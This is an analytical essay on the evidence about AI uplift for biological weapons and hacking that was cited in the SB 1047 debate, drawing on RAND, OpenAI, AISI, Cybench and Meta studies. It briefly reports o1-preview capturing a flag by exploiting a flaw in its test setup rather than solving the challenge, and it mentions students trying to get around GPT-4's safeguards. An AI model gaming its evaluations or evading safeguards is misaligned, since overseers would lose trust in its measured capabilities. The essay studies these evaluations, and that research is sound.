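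Each participant answered five written questions, one for each stage of making a biological weapon, from choosing an agent to releasing it. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the questions and the marking scheme. To avoid teaching anyone a complete method, it based each question on a different agent and process. Participants had up to five hours and typically took about three. Experts who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 marked the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each answer took and how difficult the participants found it.

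Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. GPT-4 made no clear difference to innovation, speed or perceived difficulty. In two of the five stages, students with GPT-4 scored as well as experts without it. OpenAI described this as "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

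The experts gained more than the students, but the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent a good deal of time trying to get around its safeguards. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from the experts' knowledge and how much from the missing safeguards. Nobody tested students with the unrestricted version, which would have been more useful for SB 1047 because the bill's sponsors worried about what an ordinary person could do with a model whose safeguards had failed.

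OpenAI disclosed other limitations. The student group was older and better educated than it had intended, with a median age of 25. GPT-4 could not browse the web or use other tools. The gain in completeness might partly reflect the length of chatbot answers, since people using a search engine don't always write down everything they find. OpenAI also could not say how large an improvement would be dangerous. It used a score of 8 out of 10 as a provisional level of concern. More people reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every question, but these differences were not significant either.

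### How large an effect could the trials have missed?

"No statistically significant uplift" means that the difference between the groups was too small, given how much individual results varied, to rule out chance by the usual standard. People often read it as "no uplift", but a small trial will frequently miss a real effect. Statisticians call the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size its *power*, and by convention aim for at least 80 percent.

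RAND reported a difference of −0.22 points and a t-value of −0.49. Dividing the difference by the t-value gives a standard error of about 0.45 points, a measure of how much the difference would vary if RAND repeated the experiment with new teams. With 12 teams, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 2.2 standard errors, or roughly one point, on either side of the estimate. The results are therefore compatible with chatbots making plans anywhere from about 1.2 points worse to about 0.8 points better. An improvement of 0.8 points would be more than a fifth of the internet-only teams' average score.

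Mouton and colleagues estimated that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point. That is roughly the smallest *observed* difference that would have counted as significant, so if chatbots truly improved plans by one point, RAND would have found no significant effect about half the time. The true improvement would have had to be about 1.4 points for an 80 percent chance of detection. On RAND's scale, an improvement of that size is enough to move the average plan from needing substantial revision to having several modest flaws. Mouton and colleagues thought they would need ten times as many teams to detect a difference as small as 0.22 points.

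Each comparison in OpenAI's trial was between about 25 people with GPT-4 and 25 without it. With groups that size, a single comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations. With an effect that large, a randomly chosen person with the model would outscore one without it about 70 percent of the time. The trial would probably have missed a smaller effect.

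OpenAI also applied a stricter standard because it was making 50 comparisons, across five measures, five questions and two groups of participants. At the usual 5 percent level, two or three of them would look significant by chance even if GPT-4 had no effect. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of comparisons, so a result would need a p-value below 0.1 percent. The correction makes false positives less likely but real effects much harder to detect. Under it, the trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was large enough for GPT-4 users to outscore the others about 80 percent of the time.

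OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy, and so made no correction. Either approach can be defended. Total accuracy is an obvious main measure, but a researcher who picks the main measure after seeing the data can nearly always find something significant. Researchers usually avoid this problem by naming the main measure in advance, and then they don't need to correct for the others.

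OpenAI argued that conventional statistics are poorly suited to a test meant to give early warning of a dangerous model, because they mainly guard against false positives, and a false negative could do far more harm. I think this is a fair criticism of using statistical significance as a threshold, but an inconclusive result still isn't evidence of danger. RAND's best estimate was that chatbots made plans slightly worse, and OpenAI's was that GPT-4 made answers slightly better. The trials made a very large effect from the models of 2023 unlikely, at least among people like the participants, but could not distinguish a moderate effect from none.

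### OpenAI's o1 models, September 2024

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, models trained to work through problems step by step before answering, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *o1 system card* rated both "medium" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk on a four-step scale from low to critical. Under the company's policy, a model could be released at medium but not at high. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o, its previous flagship, low. It rated the new models higher because they could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but it considered the risk limited because such experts already know a great deal.

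OpenAI asked 44 biology experts to compare models' answers to questions about biological threats with answers by other experts who had used the internet. The human answers came from the three best that OpenAI had collected for each question. Across 5,575 comparisons involving several models, the judges preferred o1-preview's answer 72 percent of the time for accuracy and 74 percent of the time for how easy the procedure would be to carry out in a laboratory. They preferred GPT-4o's answer 52 and 54 percent of the time, about level with the humans. These results are for versions without safety training, and the released versions consistently refused to answer at certain stages.

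The judges, though, estimated from the text how easy a procedure would be to follow, and nobody carried one out. The study also compared a model with a person, so it did not measure uplift, which is how much a model improves what a person can do.

OpenAI came closer to measuring uplift when it gave six biologists a week with o1-preview. All six found it significantly more useful than the internet alone, and two said it had given them information they would not have found online. But the study had no control group and relied on the biologists' own opinions.

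Other tests gave mixed results. On 108 multiple-choice questions about what had gone wrong in a laboratory procedure, o1-preview without safety training scored 75 percent and GPT-4o 57 percent. On 33 questions about planning how to copy genes, both scored 39 percent. On a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually pick up by doing the work or from colleagues, o1-preview led by only 69 to 67 percent. Models acting on their own mostly failed at simple online tasks that a laboratory assistant might do.

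The September card gave no human scores for the tacit-knowledge test, so readers could not tell whether 69 percent was good. OpenAI (2024) supplied them in December, after the veto. The median expert had scored 57 percent, and GPT-4o, the model with the low rating, had already scored higher than that. The December card also included a version of the laboratory questions that required written answers instead of multiple choice. Every model scored below the median expert's 42 percent on that version. How models compared with experts thus depended partly on the format of the test.

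The card's claim about non-experts had the least support. OpenAI stated that the models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because this takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model cannot replace. That may have been right, but the card reported no test with non-experts. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a LessWrong post from the following month, argued that evidence of o1-preview helping trained experts doesn't show whether it can help a novice.

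### From a written plan to a weapon

None of these studies tested whether anyone could make or release an agent. RAND scored plans, OpenAI scored written answers, the MIT students reported chatbots' answers, and the 40,000 molecules existed only as computer output. SB 1047's weapons category required mass casualties, so linking the studies to that harm meant assuming how much a better plan improves the chances of a successful attack.

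There were good reasons to think that the practical steps were the harder part. Mouton and colleagues cite a terrorism database in which only 36 of 209,706 attacks over 50 years used a biological weapon, and the median death toll of those attacks was zero. They also repeat the computer scientist Andrew Ng's point that planning how to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one. In its GPT-4 trial, OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous material was already online. It reasoned that because attacks are still rare, the obstacle is more likely to be access to laboratories and expertise. If so, even a clear improvement in written answers might add little real risk.

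But if practical skill is the obstacle, the most dangerous thing a chatbot could do is help someone acquire it, for example by working out from a description or photograph why an experiment had failed. The man in the pathogen case received this kind of help. The written tests of 2024 included questions about troubleshooting, but no one had observed novices in a laboratory to see whether they did better with a model. A study that assesses only people's plans could therefore miss the help that matters most.

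Studies of how AI helps people with laboratory work had only just begun when the Legislature voted. Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) report in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* that researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory started in July 2024 to assess how GPT-4o helps people with standard laboratory tasks, such as growing cells and separating them from other material. The September o1 system card describes laboratory evaluations with Los Alamos as still in development. A controlled laboratory trial with novices came later.

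## What had hacking tests shown by 2024?

By September 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, researchers had published more tests of AI models' hacking skills than of their ability to help plan biological attacks. The best models could solve beginners' exercises and exploit some published software flaws, but they failed at nearly everything harder. None of the main tests involved a bank, a power grid or a company network with people defending it.

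Those results describe only the models of 2024. No model could finish expert-level capture-the-flag challenges before April 2025, according to Ben's Bites' *Claude Mythos Preview had a 73% success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, ran the tests. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models with their safeguards off had compromised its hardest practice network in every completed run.

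### How testers score a challenge

In a CTF test, the model works through a program, often called a scaffold, that runs its commands on a practice computer and returns the output. The model reads this and picks its next command, continuing until it submits the flag or runs out of turns. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical challenge, a website that asks for a one-time password at login. The model gets a copy of the site's files containing a dummy flag, but only the live site holds the real one, so the model has to break in to get it. The right flag scores 1 and anything else scores 0, so a computer can do the marking, whereas RAND and OpenAI needed experts to judge biological plans and answers.

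A model's score still depends on choices the testers make, above all how many attempts they allow. A model with a 10 percent chance of solving a challenge on each attempt will usually fail if it gets only one. If it gets twelve and one success is enough, it will solve the challenge about 72 percent of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. Cybench's main results were based on one attempt, AISI's 2024 tests on three, and the results in OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, from early 2025, on twelve, so scores from different tests are not comparable.

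Competitors also publish their solutions online, so they may be in a model's training data. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier test on a university competition in which Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but scored no points on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended.

### Why a bank is harder

A model that solves a challenge has found a real flaw in running software and used it. Zhang and colleagues argue that well-chosen challenges are good stand-ins for real hacking. But they note that each challenge usually tests a single skill, while a real operation may chain several flaws together.

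A CTF challenge also differs from a bank because its organisers guarantee that a way in exists, tell the solver where the target is and often provide the source code. Nobody monitors the practice machine, so a solver can fail repeatedly without consequence, while failed attempts at a bank might set off an alarm. An attacker who gets into a power company's office computers must still reach the equipment that controls the grid, know how to damage it, and do so faster than engineers can restore service. CTF scores don't measure those later steps, which determine whether an attack would cause the $500 million in damage in SB 1047's definition.

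A failed challenge is also ambiguous. OpenAI warned in its o3-mini system card that the model's scores were probably lower bounds, because better scaffolding could raise them. SB 1047 counted giving a model new tools, or combining it with other software, as a "post-training modification", and would have required a developer's testing procedure to assess the risks of such changes, so a developer could not have relied on a low score from a model with only basic tools.

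### Results on competition challenges

In May 2024 AISI published tests of five unnamed, publicly available models. It gave them 83 public challenges for high-school students, 12 for university students, and 10 private ones written by its own experts. The best models solved more than half of the high-school set. On the university set they sometimes worked out what a compiled program did, but made no progress on other kinds of problem. They did about as well on the private challenges as on the public ones, so memorised solutions probably do not explain the results.

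Cybench followed in August, the month the Assembly voted on SB 1047. Zhang and colleagues at Stanford took 40 challenges from four recent professional-level competitions. They measured each challenge's difficulty by the time the first human team needed to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. This is a better measure than organisers' advance guesses, but it is the fastest team's time, so most skilled people would need longer.

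Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 7 of the 40 challenges (17.5 percent). GPT-4o solved 5, and Claude 3 Opus solved 4. Without hints, no model solved any challenge that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes. Of the challenges that the first human team had solved within 11 minutes, 73 percent were solved by at least one model.

The limit came partly from the test's design. Each model had only 15 turns and could see only its last three exchanges, while human teams could work for hours. When Zhang and colleagues allowed three attempts and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a fuller terminal, it solved 20 percent of the challenges. When they also guided it with step-by-step questions, it solved one that had taken people just over two hours. GPT-4o did worse with the same terminal. Too few experiments of this kind had been published to show policymakers what a determined user could get out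 of these models.

Zhang and colleagues wanted Cybench to stay useful for years, partly by adding new challenges. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was solving every Cybench challenge Anthropic gave it, on every attempt, and Anthropic considered the benchmark too easy to be informative.

### GPT-4 and fifteen published flaws

In April 2024, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu et al.) reported the result that sounded most alarming. The researchers tested models on "one-day" flaws, which are public but not yet fixed by some users of the software. Organisations are often slow to install fixes, so this is closer to real attacks than a puzzle with a planted flaw. The tests used 15 vulnerable systems rebuilt in an isolated environment, including website plugins, a Python package and container management software.

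GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws, or 87 percent, when given each flaw's published description and five attempts at it. It succeeded in 40 percent of individual attempts. GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none. Two widely used vulnerability scanners also scored zero, but the researchers could not run them on several of the flaws, which weakens the comparison.

When Fang and colleagues took away the description, GPT-4's success rate fell to 7 percent, or 1 flaw in 15. It identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one of them. GPT-4 was therefore much better at using a known weakness than at finding one.

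Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, argued that even the 87 percent figure overstated the model's ability. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), he found public exploits for 11 of the flaws. Most were only a few lines long, and they were often linked from the flaw's entry in the official US database. The agent could search the web, so it may have found these exploits and run them. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw without web access, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contained. He tested only one flaw, but outsiders could not check the other 14 because Fang and colleagues had not published their prompts, code or outputs. They had withheld the prompts at OpenAI's request.

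The objection is strong as a point about what GPT-4 could do, but it would have helped a developer less under SB 1047, because the bill's public-information exclusion did not clearly cover an attack that the model carried out itself. The developer might instead have invoked the exclusion for harm involving other software and argued that the public exploit caused the harm.

In June the same group published a follow-up, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024). They had several agents work together on 14 real flaws and reported up to 4.3 times the performance of earlier designs. Fang and colleagues had suspected that their single agent did badly without descriptions of the flaws partly because it picked one type of attack and never went back to try another. Scores on this kind of test have since risen a lot. In *ExploitGym*, a 2026 benchmark,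 Claude Mythos Preview, with its safeguards disabled, produced working exploits for 157 flaws.

### Meta's trial with 62 employees

On 23 July 2024 Meta, an opponent of SB 1047, published security tests of its Llama 3 models. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) included a trial of how much AI assistance improved people's hacking. It appears to be the only such trial of the period to compare novices with experts and report numbers for both. The volunteers were 31 employees with offensive security experience and 31 with technical backgrounds but no such experience.

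Each volunteer spent an hour trying to take over a practice machine using a search engine, then a second hour on a different machine using the search engine and an unmoderated version of Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model. The researchers divided the attack into four phases: finding the services running on the machine, spotting a weakness, getting in, and gaining full control.

| | Phases completed with Llama 3 compared with search only | Average time saved per phase | p-value |
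|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 22% more (39 against 32) | 9 min 12 s | 0.34 |
| Experts | 6% fewer | 1 min 44 s | 0.75 |

Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice completed all four phases under either condition. One expert was relieved to learn that the AI was "as bad as I am". Most novices still felt that the model had helped them learn faster.

The design makes these numbers hard to interpret. Everyone used the model in the second hour, so any gain might come from practice in the first. Some volunteers may also have been tired or late for a meeting by then, which would hide a gain. Wan and colleagues randomised which machine each person attacked first, but not whether they had the model first. Randomising that too would have separated the model's effect from that of practice.

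Like the biology trials, this one could detect only large effects, as Wan and colleagues acknowledged. The machines were among the easiest on the training site that supplied them, so the trial did not test whether a model helps with difficult targets. The novices already knew how to use a Linux terminal, so they had much more technical skill than the "ordinary person" in SB 1047's public-information exclusion.

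Meta also tested whether Llama 3 could carry out the stages of a ransomware attack without human help, in 85 runs against a Windows server with known flaws. The model mapped the network well, but every attempt to exploit a flaw failed. Wan and colleagues rated the risk of autonomous attacks as low, but noted that they had not tried the more elaborate prompting or scaffolds that a skilled attacker would use.

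Another experiment tested spear-phishing, in which an attacker tricks a chosen person into an action such as opening a malicious file. Human raters scored Llama 3 405B 2.62 out of 5 for persuasiveness and GPT-4 Turbo 2.90. AI models played both attacker and victim, and Wan and colleagues warned that real people might behave differently.

### OpenAI's "low" rating for o1

The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons* reports that OpenAI rated o1-preview and o1-mini low for cybersecurity. OpenAI had given GPT-4o the same rating because that model did not advance the exploitation of real-world flaws enough to count as medium. In the last weeks before the veto, OpenAI's newest ratings put the risk higher in biology than in hacking.

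OpenAI based the hacking rating on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. Its o3-mini card, which used a slightly updated version of the same collection, describes more than a hundred challenges at high-school, university and professional level. An in-house expert had removed university and professional challenges that a model could solve by copying a textbook example. In early 2025 o3-mini solved 21 percent of the professional challenges and was still rated low, so a low rating did not rule out considerable skill at competitions. In one challenge, o1-preview obtained the flag through a mistake in OpenAI's test setup, without solving the puzzle.

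Independent evidence on o1 came later. Zhang and colleagues added o1-preview to Cybench after the benchmark's August release. The model solved 10 percent of the challenges without hints, fewer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but had the highest score on the intermediate steps, 46.8 percent. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint test of the full o1 model in December, more than two months after the veto.

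### How the hacking evidence compared with the biology evidence

AISI's May 2024 tests allow the most direct comparison, because the same five models took both the science and the hacking tests. On more than 600 private questions in biology and chemistry, most of the models did about as well as people with doctorates or relevant work experience, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. In hacking, the models performed between high-school and university level.

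A model that could explain a type of attack perfectly might still fail to carry one out. The hacking test measured that ability to act, while the biology tests of 2024 measured only the ability to answer questions, so the results don't show that the models were more dangerous in biology.

Hacking researchers had run many tests of models working alone but only one real uplift trial, which lacked a separate control group. Biology had two controlled uplift trials, RAND's and OpenAI's, but almost no evidence on what a model could do alone. Outsiders could also check more of the hacking work. Zhang and colleagues published all their code and challenges, and Meta released every part of its tests that did not need people, while AISI kept its biology questions private.

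### Which critical harms the tests addressed

| Harm in SB 1047 | Closest hacking evidence | What the tests left out |
|---|---|---|
| A model conducts a cyberattack on critical infrastructure | Cybench, AISI's challenges, Fang and colleagues' 15 flaws, Meta's 85 runs, OpenAI's challenges | Defended networks, industrial equipment, the size of the damage |
| A model gives precise instructions for such an attack | Meta's trial with volunteers | Anything beyond one easy machine |
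| A model with limited human oversight does what would be a crime for a person | The same tests of models working alone | Whether a model would do this without being told to |
| Mass casualties from a CBRN weapon | None | Everything; the biology and chemistry studies apply instead |
| Other harms of comparable severity | None | Everything |

The clause on cyberattacks had the most evidence, but all of it concerned the early stages of an attack. When legislators voted, they had nothing like the simulated attack on an industrial control system that AISI later built. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports results on that simulation for models released from August 2024 onwards.

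Evidence on the clause about models acting on their own was thinner. Tests in which a model hacked a practice server on instruction showed some of the skill it would need, but not that it would act without instructions. AISI's tests of general computer work suggested that the skill was limited too. The two best models completed 20 to 40 percent of tasks that would take a human expert less than an hour, and none of the tasks that could take more than four hours. Causing $500 million in damage unaided would probably take a long sequence of steps.

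The cyberattack clause also covered a "series" of attacks, so many small ones could together reach its $500 million minimum. The cost of each attack therefore mattered, and only Fang and colleagues had tried to estimate it. They put GPT-4's cost at $8.80 per successful exploit, against $25 for a human expert, roughly assuming half an hour of work at $50 an hour. They also noted that one of their 15 flaws resembled one a thief had used to take $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange in 2016, a tenth of the bill's minimum. But they did not estimate how many real systems still had any of the 15 flaws, or what an attacker could gain from each, so their figures cannot be turned into an estimate of total losses.

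## How did each side use the evidence on SB 1047?

Supporters of SB 1047 wanted the Legislature to regulate models that did not yet exist. Their case rested on four premises:

1. Future models could help someone cause mass casualties or enormous losses.
2. Models are improving fast enough that this could happen soon.
3. Developers can test a model for such abilities before releasing it.
4. Waiting for proof would cost more than acting without it.

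A legislator who rejected any of these four claims had a reason to vote no. Critics attacked all of them, mostly in letters they exchanged with the bill's supporters in the three weeks before the Assembly voted on 28 August 2024.

### Could future models cause mass harm?

Wiener conceded in a statement for the Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 analysis that current models "do not yet possess hazardous capabilities". He wrote that safety tests by developers and independent auditors had found "warning signs" that much larger models might have them, but he did not identify the tests. The Center for AI Safety, which also supported the bill, quoted METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that had tested early versions of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. METR thought it was "no longer obvious" that models more capable than GPT-4 and Claude would be unable to copy themselves or cause catastrophic harm.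 This was a good reason to test the next models, but METR had not found that they would be dangerous.

The Chamber of Progress told the same committee that the bill dealt in "speculative fiction" with "no basis in reality". The committee's staff replied by citing Hinton's and Bengio's endorsements of the bill and a 2023 statement in which hundreds of researchers and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed it, so supporters had clearly not invented the worry. But the statement contained no evidence and no estimate of how likely extinction was.

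In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection asked whether GPT-4 could cause a critical harm and answered, "Possible, but unlikely." It cited no weapons or hacking study for this answer. The committee also thought that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power set by the bill's threshold might one day be dangerous, and that models above the threshold might turn out to be "completely harmless". It therefore proposed letting a state agency adjust the threshold from 2027, a power that the final bill kept in a different form.

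### Lofgren's letter and its two sources

Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, argued in a letter to Wiener on 7 August that the bill concentrated on hypothetical risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons resulting from advanced models. She also argued that the tests the bill depended on were "significantly underdeveloped" and that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models, whose weights anyone can download.

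Her source for the claim about evidence was *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a position paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and 23 others. They asked what marginal risk open models pose compared with closed models and older technology. They argued that a study of this risk should describe the threat, the existing risk and the existing defenses. It should then give evidence of the added risk, consider how easily society could adapt, and state its assumptions.

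Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to seven published studies of different kinds of misuse and judged six of them incomplete. They found that their biology example, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, gave no evidence of marginal risk. They concluded that existing research was "insufficient" to characterise the marginal risk of open models, but cautioned that an incomplete study was not necessarily flawed.

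This supports Lofgren's sentence if we read it literally, since little research had shown that models added much to the danger of weapons. It does not support the stronger claim that the danger was small, because the paper found that the research could not settle the question. The paper was also about open models as of February 2024, while SB 1047 covered open and closed models of a size that did not yet exist.

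Kapoor and colleagues were more definite about hacking. They considered the marginal risk from using open models to find software flaws low, since attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. This judgement assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders, and it did not cover malware, which they thought needed separate analysis. They did find that open models posed a considerable marginal risk in the creation of fake sexual images of real people, which fits Lofgren's view that legislators should deal with existing harms first.

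Lofgren's other source was a July 2024 report on open models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency. She said the agency advised the government not to restrict open models "at this time" and to monitor them for emerging risks. SB 1047 would not have banned open models, though Lofgren expected its liability rules to have much the same effect. The advice to monitor arguably supported Wiener's case, because dangerous abilities are hard to monitor without testing for them.

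### Wiener's reply

Wiener answered on 11 August. He objected to the word "existential" and wrote that the bill addressed tangible threats such as new pathogens and attacks on the electric grid or banks. He called these risks well documented and cited press reporting, statements by AI companies and federal guidance.

His main source was a Bloomberg investigation published nine days earlier. He said it showed that today's models were "rapidly approaching" a dangerous level of ability in building biological weapons. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that the biochemist and former UN weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande brought a dozen test tubes to a White House briefing. The tubes held ingredients that could have started a pandemic "if assembled correctly", and a chatbot had given him the recipe.

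Casagrande was far from an ordinary person, and assembling the ingredients is the step that needs laboratory skill. The demonstration included no comparison with what he could have found using a search engine. It was also old, since Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons*, a podcast on the same story, dates the briefing to April 2023, before RAND began its trial. The investigation gave Wiener better evidence that the models were improving. An expert who had tested one of them intensively told Bloomberg that such tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" in a year, though readers could not check the tests behind this judgment.

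The company statements were more guarded than Wiener's use of them suggests. In its March 2023 system card for GPT-4, OpenAI judged that access to the model was not enough by itself to let someone make such a weapon, but could change what information that person could get. Wiener's source for Anthropic was the July 2023 Senate testimony of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Kasperowicz reports in *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns* that Amodei described a six-month study with biosecurity experts and told senators that some steps in making a biological weapon required knowledge "that can't be found on Google or in textbooks". He testified that models could supply some of those steps, incompletely and unreliably, and might supply all of them within two or three years.

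Wiener also cited the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had listed CBRN weapons among the risks of generative AI in a July 2024 guide. But in the same passage NIST noted recent research, apparently the trials by RAND and OpenAI, in which language models had given minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered. NIST was concerned about what future models might do.

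Wiener's sources showed that companies, federal agencies and weapons experts took the risk seriously, and that some expected it to grow. None showed that a model had made anyone, including novices, more capable of an attack than the internet alone would have. Lofgren wrote mostly about what researchers had demonstrated and Wiener mostly about what they expected, so both could have been right.

### How soon?

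On the day Lofgren wrote to Wiener, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders in support of the bill. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), they called the risks "probable and significant enough" to justify safety testing, while accepting that the nature and timing of those risks were uncertain. They saw a real possibility that some would emerge "within years, rather than decades". They named no study and relied on their standing as experts.

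On 14 August Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist, took part in a demonstration for lawmakers in Sacramento. He had co-written both the MIT classroom exercise and the open-model study that Kapoor and colleagues had found incomplete. Courthouse News' *California AI regulation bill heads to must-pass hearing* reports that he did not consider current models good enough to help someone cause a pandemic, because they still made errors that would mislead an attacker. He called the present risk small but not zero, and thought models might be good enough in two to five years at the current rate of progress.

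On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that present systems were "in most cases not yet capable" of catastrophic harm, but that the trend made it likely they soon would be. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that its work with biodefense and cyber experts pointed to serious misuse "perhaps in as little as 1-3 years". The company presumably had better data than most participants, but neither letter included any. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, though a less obvious one than its competitors', because it was asking for rules that would apply to itself.

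Wiener based the case for extrapolating on computing power, telling the Senate committee that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing used to train it, while its performance on any one task is harder to predict. In a letter to the Speaker of the Assembly on 19 August, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another Democratic member of Congress from California, disputed claims about new abilities emerging in larger models (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). They cited a 2023 paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, in which Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that sudden jumps in ability often come from the way researchers score a test. With a different scoring method, the same models improve smoothly.

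Evidence of smooth progress weakens the claim that dangerous abilities will appear without warning, but it does not show that models stop improving. If anything, smooth progress would make Wiener's extrapolation more reliable, because tests of smaller models would be a better guide to larger ones.

Supporters lacked a series of comparable results on weapons. The few trials had differed in their tasks and participants, so nobody could say whether uplift was growing. The public evidence of a trend was better for hacking, though the forecasters mostly talked about biology. In Fang and colleagues' test, GPT-4 had exploited most of the published flaws, while GPT-3.5 had exploited none.

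| Forecast | What might happen | Period it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023: two to three years | Models supply every missing step of a biological attack | July 2025 to July 2026 |
| Anthropic, August 2024: as little as one to three years | Serious misuse, for example in hacking or biology | August 2025 to August 2027 |
| Esvelt, August 2024: two to five years | A model can help someone cause a pandemic | August 2026 to August 2029 |
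| Bengio and colleagues, August 2024: years, not decades | Some catastrophic risks emerge | No dates |

By June 2025 the governor's expert group had found that evidence of CBRN risks from novices using models "has grown", in a passage quoted by Scott Wiener's office. In 2026 his office noted that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Anthropic's forecast on hacking has therefore held up well. In September 2026 CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. The blocked accounts are weaker evidence on biology, because they show that people tried to use a model in worrying ways but not how much it would have helped them.

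### Could developers test for the danger?

Lofgren's best argument was that developers had no standardised evaluation to confirm with confidence that a system could cause a critical harm. OpenAI's trial supports her, since the company could not say how large an improvement in participants' scores would be dangerous.

Her claim that SB 1047 required firms to "adhere" to guidance that did not yet exist was weaker. The version before the Senate committee in April would have required developers to incorporate such guidance, but by June they only had to "consider" it. In reply, Wiener pointed to a detailed draft on managing misuse risks that NIST had published in July, and to the testing commitments leading companies had made at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. These showed that developers could run tests and had agreed to do so, but not that the tests could tell a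 dangerous model from a safe one.

Anthropic's July letter is the most useful evidence on this question because the company had already tried out its Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan much like the safety and security protocols in the bill. Anthropic reported that its leaders had spent months drafting the policy and that applying it to a first product launch had still "uncovered many ambiguities". It compared such policies to wet clay and warned that if the state fixed the details now, the whole industry might have to follow poor practices for years. It also asked the Legislature to expect less of independently repeatable tests, partly because a company could not specify every test before a training run lasting several months.

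Anthropic proposed that, rather than wait, the state should require companies to publish a protocol and be honest about it, but let them decide its contents. After a catastrophe, the quality of the protocol would help determine whether the company was liable. By Anthropic's estimate, the August amendments moved the bill about halfway towards this proposal. They dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, which would have overseen developers, and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain and still worried about how binding the audit rules might become.

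Sunny Gandhi, a vice president at the co-sponsor Encode Justice, argued that the immaturity of testing was a reason to pass the bill, because the law would give companies a reason to develop better methods. Gandhi made this argument in *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to Lofgren and eight other House members, and Anthropic agreed in August. The argument is plausible, but it changes the premise from reliable tests already existing to the law helping to produce them. Legislators would therefore have to accept some years in which companies complied by running tests of doubtful value.

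An early version of the bill called for developers to decide before training whether a model could have a hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22 because developers cannot test a model before it exists. The Senate committee replied that a developer unable to rule out the danger could still train the model if it took precautions. The Assembly committee removed the provision in June anyway.

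The other objection is harder to answer, because a developer can test some modified versions of its model but not every one that others might make. Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the computing used to train it. But small amounts of further training can change a model's behavior. The Assembly committee compared OpenAI's guidance that changes begin to appear after about 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) with a leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4's original training. By those figures, behavior can shift after one 65-millionth of the original training. The *Floor Alert* that CalChamber and its allies sent to legislators in August gave the example of someone training a model on CBRN data that its developer had never used. The final bill did not offer a better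 test, but it required reasonable care instead of certainty and added the exclusions described above.

### Would waiting cost more than acting?

Both legislative committees quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that waiting for concrete harms "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late". Bengio and colleagues predicted that dropping the bill's basic measures would look like a historic mistake within a year, once the next generation of models arrived. At Esvelt's press conference, Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor, argued that uncertainty was a reason for the bill, because testing would show whether a model had abilities that someone could misuse.

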